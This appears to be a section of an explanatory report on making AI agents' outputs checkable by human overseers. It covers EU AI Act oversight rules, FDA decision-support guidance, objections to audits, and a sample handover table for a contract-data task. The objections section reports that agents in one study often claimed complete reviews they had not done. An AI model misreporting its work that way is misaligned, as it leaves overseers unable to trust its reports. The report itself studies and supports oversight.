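The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Article 13*, on transparency, currently requires that the organization using such a system be able to interpret its output. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and limits. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output and how to read its logs.

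The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Where a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

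Neither article specifies the form of an output. A paragraph, a table or a log could satisfy both, as long as people can interpret it. The law also doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the two articles, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

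Standards may eventually cover the form of AI outputs in more detail. DIN, the German standards body, accepted public comments until October 7, 2026, on a draft about human oversight, part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

### What the FDA asks about medical software

Under US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that it should let a clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that clinicians rely mainly on their own judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is dated January 29, 2026.

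The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe the intended patients, the information the software needs, how it works, the data behind it and how well it did in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example from the guidance, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in medical guidelines and whether the record lacks any expected information.

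The guidance comes closer to specifying a form than the EU's rules do, but it mostly concerns content. It recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first and avoiding information overload, without prescribing a layout. It isn't binding, and developers can use another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that analyzes medical images fails a different criterion, so the FDA would treat an AI system that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs as a device even if it explained its diagnoses well.

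Software can meet the criterion and still mislead clinicians. The criterion covers whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but not whether they do so or how many errors they catch. The medical students in Khanna's study could review the patient's details, but wrong explanations still misled them. According to the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests, but these would reveal this problem only if some of the recommendations in the test were wrong.

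### Objections and replies

Checkable outputs take time to prepare and read. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. Sampling keeps the total down, and Bodkin and colleagues think the audits are well worth the time for leading AI companies, though they accept that the audits may be hard to extend to others. But sampling doesn't help someone who has to approve a particular output. That person benefits more if software gathers the evidence and puts it beside each claim.

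Requirements can also turn into form-filling. Smyth's agents, which often claimed complete reviews they hadn't done, could just as easily have ticked a box marked "all files read". People can comply superficially too, for example by cramming before an audit, though short notice and follow-up questions make that harder. When an agent does the work, a company can have software fill in whatever the software can record directly, such as which files the agent opened.

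Checkable systems may also be less capable. The legibility tax comes from training models to be checkable, whereas attaching a log requires no retraining. Guarantees are more restrictive, because a company that accepted only proven work would have to give up every task it couldn't specify. Bodkin and colleagues expect that companies may be tempted to weaken audits to keep up with rivals, and see shared standards backed by outside mandates as the strongest safeguard.

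False confidence is harder to address, because the evidence can cause it. Online research seemed to do so for Recchia's participants, as did the requirements list for people in the Microsoft study. Better design might help, but a company can find out whether it does only by putting known errors into some outputs and counting how many of those outputs its reviewers approve.

### An example handover

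The agent that entered 54 days instead of 45 for Harrow could hand over this page with its work on the twelve supplier contracts. The last column shows how much researchers have tested each part on people.

| Part | Example | Who supplies it | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Copy the payment terms from the 12 contracts in this folder into the billing file." | Software copies it | No |
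| Count | 12 contracts in the folder, 12 rows, no blanks | Software | No |
| Terms and sources | Harrow, 54 days. Clause 7.2: "Payment is due within 45 days of the invoice date." | The agent gives the term and clause number, and software copies the clause | In part. Clickable sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, but copied clauses are untested |
| Changes to the file | `- harrow: 30` `+ harrow: 54` | Software compares the two versions | In part. Studies have measured what people catch in diffs, but not whether adding one to a report helps |
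| Test | Every term is a whole number from 1 to 120: passed | The company writes it and software runs it | No |
| Assumptions | "Voss's contract doesn't say when the 35 days start. I assumed the invoice date." | Agent | Yes, together with a list of requirements. People caught no more errors than with an ordinary trace |
| Not checked | "I didn't look for later amendments to the contracts." | Agent | No |

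The reviewer can find the Harrow error by comparing 54 with 45 in the third row. The test passes because 54 is a plausible term, so the reviewer can't tell from a pass whether the term matches the contract. The page has no summary or green check marks, since either could make the work seem sound before the reviewer has compared anything.

Some errors would still get through. If the agent cited a clause about a different kind of payment, software would still copy that clause accurately. The last two rows also depend on the agent to identify and report what it assumed or skipped.

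Nobody has tested the page as a whole. An experiment could give some reviewers this page and others an ordinary summary of the same work, with errors in half of the files. Comparing the two groups' false acceptances and false alarms would show whether the page helped.
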